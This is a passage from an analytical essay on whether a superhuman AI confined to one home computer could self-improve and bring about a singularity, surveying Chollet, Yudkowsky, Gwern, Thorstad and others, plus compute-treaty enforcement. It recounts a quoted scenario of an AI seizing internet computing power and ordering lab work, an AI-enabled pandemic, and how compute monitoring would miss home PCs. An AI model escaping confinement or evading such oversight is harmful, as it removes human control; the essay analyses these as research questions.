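When a compiler compiles its own code, the new version runs faster, but it doesn't produce faster programs because it follows the same rules for translating them. If the new version compiles the same code again, the result is identical, so the improvement stops until somebody writes better rules.

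This shows that a fixed procedure applied to itself can stop producing improvements almost immediately. But people write better rules for compilers, so a program as capable as a good programmer could too. The comparison therefore doesn't refute premise 3 for a machine that already has human-level software, as premise 1 assumes.

Chiang also argued more broadly that recursive self-improvement happens in human civilisation as a whole and not in individuals, according to *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply that accepts most of his points. Programmers who write better compilers learned from other programmers and use tools that they couldn't have built alone. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, says Chiang was arguing against the idea of programs that design better versions of themselves "without end". Chiang's article says only that the singularity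 "will probably never come", a forecast that *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* quotes and then disputes.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, made a more detailed argument of this kind in a November 2017 essay. Yudkowsky calls the essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in his reply, but Chollet's website lists it as "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion", which fits its arguments better.

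Chollet held that intelligence exists only in relation to particular problems and surroundings. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. On his blog, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and said that citing it was "not a promising sign".

Yudkowsky explained the objection with coin flips. If every possible sequence of flips is equally likely, then after a thousand heads in a row the next flip is still 50-50, and no method can predict it. Real coins are more regular than that. A rule devised in the eighteenth century estimates the chance of heads after M heads and N tails as:

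(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives heads a probability of 5/6 on the next toss. The rule isn't tuned to any particular coin, yet it learns the bias of nearly all coins. A method can therefore be general in our world even if it would fail in most imaginable worlds.

The rest of Chollet's case is harder to dismiss when the AI runs on a home computer. He argued that most human intelligence is stored outside brains, in books, tools and institutions. People with exceptionally high IQs don't achieve proportionally exceptional power, and he took this as evidence that surroundings matter more than brains. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains are nearly the same, so differences among them reveal little about what a very different mind could do. He wrote that no person could have reinvented Go alone and then beaten the best players, as AlphaGo Zero did. He also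 noted that the chess champion Garry Kasparov once won a game against thousands of people who chose their moves together online.

These examples show that a single system can outdo many people, but both are board games, where the rules supply everything a player needs to practise. A machine that starts with an open-weight model and a large library would have much of civilisation's written knowledge, but not the laboratories, suppliers and colleagues that produce new knowledge.

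Chollet's last claim was that self-improving systems progress linearly or level off because other parts of the system hold them back. In the podcast interview *François Chollet* (AI Podcast Clips), he said recursive self-improvement is "absolutely a real thing" but typically isn't explosive, since improving one part turns another into a bottleneck.

Yudkowsky answered that the world economy has grown exponentially for a long time despite its bottlenecks. This is evidence against Chollet's general claim, but only weak evidence that a confined computer could do the same, because the economy grew partly by adding people, machines and energy. Yudkowsky also imagined AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but can't do new physics or biology experiments, and guessed that they might progress 50 times faster. His researchers had computers to experiment on in addition to the hardware that ran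 their minds. On one home computer, the thinking and the experiments would have to share a processor.

### When each step is harder than the last

The writer and technologist Ramez Naam argued that rising difficulty would stop a self-improving AI. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes his posts at length and disputes them. Suppose the difficulty of designing an AI grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it can handle twice the difficulty. The square root of 2 is about 1.4, so it can design an AI only 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or 70% as intelligent as itself. Naam's second post included a chart by a reader, Paul Baumbart, in which intelligence converged on a limit under almost every assumption of rising difficulty.

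Gwern replied that an AI getting stupider in this way makes no sense, because it could "design" an equally intelligent AI by copying itself. The table shows that copying makes a large difference. It starts with an AI of intelligence 1 that can build one of intelligence 2, and gives every generation the same hardware and time. In the first column of results, each AI designs its successor from scratch. In the other two, it starts from a copy of itself and only has to do the additional work.

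| Generation | From scratch, difficulty N² | From a copy, difficulty N² | From a copy, exponential difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 4 | about 1,500 | about 11 |

Only the first process has a limit, which is 4. In the second, intelligence grows by about 1.5 per generation indefinitely. It would eventually far exceed human level, but this isn't an explosion because the gains never get larger. If difficulty rises exponentially, growth becomes extremely slow but has no maximum.

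Rising difficulty alone can therefore prevent the acceleration that premise 3 requires, but it doesn't make superhuman AI impossible on fixed hardware. In the last column, progress is so slow that it has effectively stopped. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* illustrates this with a company that spends $5 million on research to make a $10 million production process 3% cheaper. The research saves $300,000 a year, so it takes more than 16 years to pay for itself and can't fund an accelerating series of improvements.

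Naam compared designing intelligence to problems for which exact solutions take exponentially more computation as the problems grow, such as finding the shortest route through many cities. Gwern also objected to this comparison, because people rarely need exact solutions. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

An AI that could solve only slightly harder problems than people might still beat them almost every time in a long contest. For example, Gwern compared Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882 with a 2016 chess program rated 3358. The standard formula for chess ratings gives the program an expected score of 94% per game. If that is its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time.

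Naam assumed fixed resources, and Gwern's simplest answer is that a capable AI could usually acquire more processors. That answer doesn't apply to a single home computer. Gwern concedes that Naam's assumption might fit "an AI permanently confined to a single computer", but asks how intelligent such an AI could be if it can't get out. Being unable to get out doesn't show that the AI lacks intelligence, since whether it can leave may depend on how its owner has connected it.

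All these numbers depend on intelligence being a single quantity. Baumbart's chart defined it as the ability to do AI research, which is at least relevant. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that such a chart has nothing on its vertical axis that could grow exponentially unless all minds can be ranked on one scale. The same problem affects claims that intelligence must level off.

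### Thorstad's case against fast growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepted for the sake of argument that machines might get close to human intelligence. He disputed the next claim, that self-improving machines would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

He first showed how strong this claim is. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% growth a year, and twenty years with doubling every two years. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. In a well-known 1960 paper, forecasters fitted a similar curve to world population and wrongly projected that it would become infinite in 2026.

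Thorstad gave five reasons for doubt:

- The claim is extraordinary, so it needs very strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process, however much everything else speeds up.
- Growth runs into physical constraints, such as the energy a chip can take without overheating.
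- Intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors in the best chips rose 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

The second and third reasons apply fully to a home computer. The fourth applies even more strongly, because a confined machine can't replace its chip at all.

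The fifth argument depends on how intelligence is measured. Thorstad cited research by Thompson and colleagues in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. But the rating scale is logarithmic. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Nobody has established whether ratings or odds are the better measure of intelligence.

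Thorstad also criticised the philosopher David Chalmers's defence of the singularity hypothesis. Chalmers's argument requires that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that a small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to the invention of the computer. Thorstad replied that this is one example from the beginning of the field, when easy discoveries were still available, and can't show that the same proportion would hold through many rounds of self-improvement.

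This is a strong case against confidence in an explosion, and it is stronger for one computer than for the AI industry. Thorstad's reasons put the burden of proof on defenders of the singularity hypothesis, but he said explicitly that they don't make it physically impossible. He was also arguing against fast growth, so most of what he wrote would be consistent with a machine that took centuries to become superhuman.

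### Better hardware and real-world tests

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, objected more directly in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026). He said that an AI can't recursively improve itself unless it can also improve its training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world. He called the idea of AIs generating ever better AIs by themselves "nonsense". He noted that programs have refined their performance through feedback for decades, but that doing the research needed to create a more powerful successor is much harder.

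If Bentley's hardware condition is necessary, a confined computer cannot reach a singularity. But software has improved greatly on unchanged hardware, and an AI made more efficient finishes its next piece of research sooner. Yampolskiy took nearly the opposite view, that a system needs new algorithms to become better at improving itself.

Live Science also describes A-Evolve-Training, a system that modestly improved a language model with 30 billion parameters over four rounds, using the results of each round to change how it approached the next experiments. Bentley doubted that such experiments lead to real recursive self-improvement, and four rounds of modest gains are weak evidence that they do. But the gains do show that some improvement of this kind is possible without better hardware.

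Bentley's argument is much stronger against unlimited improvement. A fixed processor can do only so many operations per second, and once the software makes the best possible use of them, further progress requires another processor. His demand for real-world tests applies only to some goals. Proving theorems or writing faster code doesn't require them, but nobody can know that a design for a medicine, robot or better chip works until somebody builds and tests it.

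### Where the ceiling is

Improvement on one machine has a limit, which nobody in this debate needs to deny. A computer with 512 GB of memory can be in only finitely many states, so it can hold only finitely many different programs. On any test with a time limit, at least one of those programs does at least as well as all the others. Once the machine runs that program, no further improvement on that test is possible.

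Some tasks have an even lower ceiling. Yampolskiy noted that researchers have completely solved checkers, so no amount of intelligence can improve on the best play. But he thought that AI in general was probably very far from its upper limits. Yudkowsky also accepted that growth must end, but argued that a process with limits isn't necessarily harmless, giving the example of a supernova, whose heat is finite.

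Anyone arguing that a home computer can't produce superhuman AI has to show that the ceiling on the AI's intelligence is low. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* suggests that it might be, because intelligence could become much harder to increase soon after it passes human level, as a mind has to handle ever more facts and ever subtler links between them. The essay compares this to rocketry. If the Earth were even moderately larger, rockets could hardly reach orbit, because most of their fuel goes into lifting the rest of their fuel. The essay presents such a limit on intelligence only as conceivable. It also considers an outcome in which progress stops at a level that is "merely" somewhat superhuman, with profound effects that might still fall well short of a singularity.

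The most intelligent AI a gaming PC could run is very unlikely to be exactly as intelligent as a human. Evolution had to fit the brain into a skull and run it on 20 watts, and those limits don't determine what a computer can do. The PC's limit could still be below human level, because a graphics card may be worse than a brain at the work a brain does, as Cannell believes.

The information argument can prove that very small machines have a low ceiling. A computer with one megabyte of storage can't hold what an educated person knows, whatever program it runs. The argument fails for a modern desktop if Byrnes is right that a person's knowledge fits in 100 GB. It would succeed if a mind needed 100 terabytes, one byte for every synapse, but nobody has shown that a mind that works differently from a brain needs nearly that much.

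A limit based on speed would be harder to prove. The proof would have to cover every program that fits on the machine, including ones that use methods nobody has thought of. Such proofs are difficult even for precisely defined problems. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method can always find the shortest route through a set of cities, but nobody has proved it in more than fifty years. For doing science better than people, researchers don't have a definition precise enough to use in a proof.

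## Whether one confined machine could amount to a singularity

Suppose a home computer runs a superhuman AI, which nobody has proved impossible. Premise 4 of the "yes" case is that this one machine would be enough to cause a singularity, in which technology changes too fast for people to predict or control. But a confined machine can only produce output, so its effect on the world depends on who reads that output and what they can do with it.

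### Sealed, consulted or connected

A fully sealed machine might undergo an intelligence explosion, but this couldn't be a singularity, because nobody would read the machine's output. Even if it redesigned itself a thousand times and settled every famous conjecture in mathematics, its only effect on the outside world would be the electricity it used.

A machine that answers questions can change the world as far as people are willing and able to act on its advice. Reading soon becomes a bottleneck, since even a laptop can write much faster than a person can read. But the most valuable answers may be short. The paper that introduced the Transformer, for example, has fewer than 20 pages. People also have to check whether an answer is right, which can take minutes for a faster program but might take years for advice on economic policy.

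In stories about an AI that transforms the world overnight, the AI usually gains access to more hardware. *Thinkism*, an essay by Kevin Kelly on The Technium, quotes one in which a new AI takes over all the unused computing power on the internet within hours. It then works out how to design proteins, emails rush orders to laboratories, and two days later has the parts for a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology. A confined machine can't take over other computers. If an AI with access to outside hardware brought about a singularity, that wouldn't show that one home computer could.

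### Which feedback loops fit inside the machine

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. They estimate how far each could raise effective compute (computation multiplied by software efficiency) before reaching physical limits.

| Loop | What AI improves | Room for growth | Open to a confined machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, training data and other programs | about 13 orders of magnitude | Yes |
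| Chip technology | The design of chips and of the equipment that makes them | about 6 | It can write designs but can't use the new chips |
| Chip production | The number of chips, with robots helping to build them | about 5 on Earth | No |

The production estimate assumes that AI chips, which use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, could take a share 100 times larger, and that solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold.

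Only the software loop can run entirely inside one computer. All three loops together could raise effective compute by about 24 orders of magnitude with energy collected on Earth. A machine limited to the software loop would fall short of that by 11 orders of magnitude, a factor of 100 billion. Davidson and colleagues warn that progress could slow long before it reaches any of these limits.

A machine that answers questions could still contribute to better hardware. Suppose it designs a chip that does ten times as much work per joule. A manufacturer builds the chip, and data centres everywhere use it to run their AI systems, getting ten times as much computing from their electricity. The machine that designed the chip still has its old processor, so it designs the next one no faster than before.

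### Work that takes calendar time

Kelly objects that the idea of an overnight singularity confuses intelligence with work. He coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that a sufficiently clever mind can solve any problem by thinking about it. Most science also requires experiments, and experiments on living things have to wait for processes such as cell division, which thinking faster doesn't speed up. Simulations can run much faster than real cells, but someone has to check them against real cells before relying on them.

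Physical products need trials because designers never know everything that affects them. A drug can work in a simulation and then damage the liver through a reaction nobody modelled. A chip can pass every software test and still be worthless if the factory can't make enough working copies. A new factory has to deal with impure materials, worn machinery and late suppliers.

Testing whether a drug slows ageing takes years, however quickly a machine designs it. Laboratory mice live for two or three years, so finding out whether the drug makes them live longer takes about that long. A trial that followed people from the age of 60 until they died would take decades.

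The time needed for physical trials limits how much intelligence can speed things up. Suppose a new drug now takes ten years, with four years of thinking and six of trials. If thinking took no time, the drug would still take six years, so development would be only about 1.7 times as fast. However, a better thinker could also choose better drugs to test. If one candidate in ten now passes its trials and the machine proposed only drugs that would pass, the same number of trials would produce ten times as many useful drugs, though the first of them would still take six years to arrive.

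Kelly may underestimate how much existing data can reveal. DeepMind's AlphaFold program predicts the shapes of many proteins without a new experiment on each one. But it learned from more than 100,000 protein shapes that laboratories had measured over about fifty years. A home computer with a large scientific library might find other patterns that people have missed, but only where somebody has already collected suitable data.

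Kelly expects a superhuman AI to accelerate science considerably. His conclusion that the singularity will always seem near but never arrive is harder to defend, because his examples come from biology and physics, and software doesn't need years of trials. If a confined machine found a better way to build AI, it could test the method itself, and other people could start using it the same day.

### One kilowatt against a gigawatt

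Other people would also have far more hardware to run it on. A gaming PC with an RTX 5090 uses up to about 1 kW. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), SpaceX's Colossus 2 had about 946 MW for its computing equipment in November 2026, and New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, had about 1,037 MW. Each site therefore has very roughly a million times the power of the PC. Epoch expects such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time.

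If both did the same amount of computation per watt, Colossus 2 could do a year of the PC's work in 33 seconds. The real gap is probably larger. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of proposed AI treaties, equates 10 MW with about 10,000 H100 processors, or 1 kW each. Since an H100 is nearly five times as fast as an RTX 5090, Colossus 2 would be more than four million times as fast as the PC.

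Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single data-centre site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. An AI on a home computer would have to double its software efficiency every seven months to keep the gap from widening, even if the data centre's software never improved.

Someone with a data centre could instead run the home computer's software. If the owner published the software and it took up 100 GB, downloading it at 100 megabits per second would take a little over two hours. A company that devoted Colossus 2 to it could then run about a million copies, or more if the data centre's chips ran it more efficiently. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level AIs almost as soon as anybody knows how to build one.

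Byrnes also argued that even if AI never surpassed von Neumann, being able to create any number of von Neumanns at $10 an hour each would radically change the world. In January 2023, customers could rent eight powerful data-centre processors for less than that. His argument depends on having many copies. A single von Neumann on a home computer would be an extraordinary adviser, but so was the original, and people could still follow what was happening around them during his lifetime.

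A machine fast or clever enough to do the work of a thousand excellent researchers might make its owner rich and advance several fields at once. But a large research institute does about as much, and the world has many of them. For one computer to bring about a singularity on its own, its ideas would have to be so good that quantity hardly mattered, and people would have to carry them out very quickly.

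A discovery on one machine could therefore much more plausibly start a singularity than complete one there. Premise 4 could be true if "suffice" means only that the machine makes the discovery that starts the singularity, but it is probably false if the machine has to bring about the change without data centres and factories to multiply its work.

### Being good enough and being ahead

Comparing one machine with larger ones can also be misleading. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that some acts require a certain level of ability, regardless of how capable others are, so a smaller AI that reaches that level could perform them even if larger AIs are smarter. He is responding to the objection that bigger AIs will always be smarter than smaller ones, so only the balance of power between them matters.

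His main example is a deliberately caused pandemic, which he thinks one or a few AIs with von Neumann's scientific ability could probably bring about. More capable AIs elsewhere would prevent this only if their owners used them to protect the world, and he doubts the owners would. He compares their likely inaction with the response to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Governments and scientific institutions haven't banned it, even though they have plenty of intelligence and power.

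This is a good argument that one small system could matter enormously. It supports premise 4 less well, because a confined machine would need people to carry out its plans. A pandemic would also be more likely to slow technological change than to make it explode.

Relative ability still matters for discoveries, because the home computer has to make them first. A better training algorithm works equally well whoever finds it, but finding it on a home computer changes nothing if a large laboratory already has it. Byrnes thinks the first human-level AI could well appear on modest hardware, because people do far more experimenting on small clusters than on giant ones. A startup or university group that found a much better algorithm might develop it on whatever computers it had. But he is describing many people trying different ideas on different machines, and the chance that one of them succeeds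 is much higher than the chance that a particular computer does.

A small system built for the job might do better than its size suggests. In a 2018 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano spoke of a crow-level AI that outcompetes human scientists. He thought AIs hardly more sophisticated than crows could do a significant part of people's intellectual work, though another significant part would require much more.

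If a purpose-built AI scientist needed a hundredth of the computation and memory of a human-level mind, a home computer with only enough capacity for one such mind could run 100 of these scientists instead. This would make an important discovery on one machine more likely. But Christiano said only that such a system was conceivable, and its experiments would take as long as anyone else's. Given the power ratio above, Colossus 2 could run about 95 million of these scientists.

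### What rules about computing power would miss

Large data centres are easier to regulate than home computers because they are expensive, use a lot of electricity and depend on specialised chips. Rules that apply only above a certain amount of training computation, or only to large groups of chips, would not cover a capable AI on a gaming PC.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues, all at MIRI, proposes such rules. Under its draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence until people could develop it safely. The table shows the treaty's limits on training and how long an RTX 5090 would take to reach them at 40% of its full speed.

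| Computation used in training | Proposed rule | Time on one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | up to 3.8 years |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 3.8 to 380 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | more than 380 years |

The treaty would also ban groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Matching their 16-bit computing power would take about 75 RTX 5090s, so a single gaming PC is far below the limit.

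Some training on a home computer would still fall under the treaty. Twenty years of learning at Byrnes's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or about 6 × 10²² FLOP, would require approval, but an inspector who isn't looking for single graphics cards would have no way of knowing about it. If the "many months" on one consumer card that Byrnes suggests were enough, the training wouldn't need approval.

Scher and colleagues consider their checks practical because leading AI developers need thousands of specialised chips. But they say nobody knows how much training computation would produce dangerous abilities, and they expect better algorithms to keep making small training runs more capable. Their treaty would therefore also restrict research into AI algorithms, and inspectors would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Those methods would work poorly against an AI doing its own research on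 a home PC, because the owner might be the only person who could report it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that new ways of developing AI could make the treaty less effective.

Koopmanschap and Barten found that as dangerous AI needs less computation, finding hidden computers is the first part of enforcement to fail. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 MW, which is 10,000 times the power of a gaming PC. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis and call for research on whether the cards could be used to break an agreement.

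Byrnes is more pessimistic. He expects tens of thousands of individuals and groups to be able to train a superintelligence once people know the new kind of algorithm he has in mind. Knowing where the giant data centres are and what they run would then help only slightly.

The effect of such rules depends partly on premise 4. If a discovery on a home computer needed data centres to transform the world, inspectors would miss the discovery but could still prevent people from running it on a huge scale. They would have less control if ordinary PCs were enough to run it on that scale. Byrnes cites sales of 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, apparently mostly to people with gaming PCs. If one such card can run a human-level mind, as he thinks likely, those cards alone could run 130,000 of them outside any monitored facility. If a single home computer could transform the world by itself, monitoring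 data centres wouldn't help.

A hardware limit that covered home computers would have to be extremely strict. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, a forum post, points out that people could combine thousands of permitted machines, so the limit for each would have to be perhaps a thousand times lower than the level considered dangerous. It suggests that desktops would probably have to be substantially less powerful than a Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap hobbyist computer with 4 GB of memory that runs at about 13.5 billion FLOP/s. An RTX 5090 is more than 15,000 times faster. The post acknowledges that an immediate ban would cause chaos, and that trying to remove powerful computers people already own might simply create a black market.
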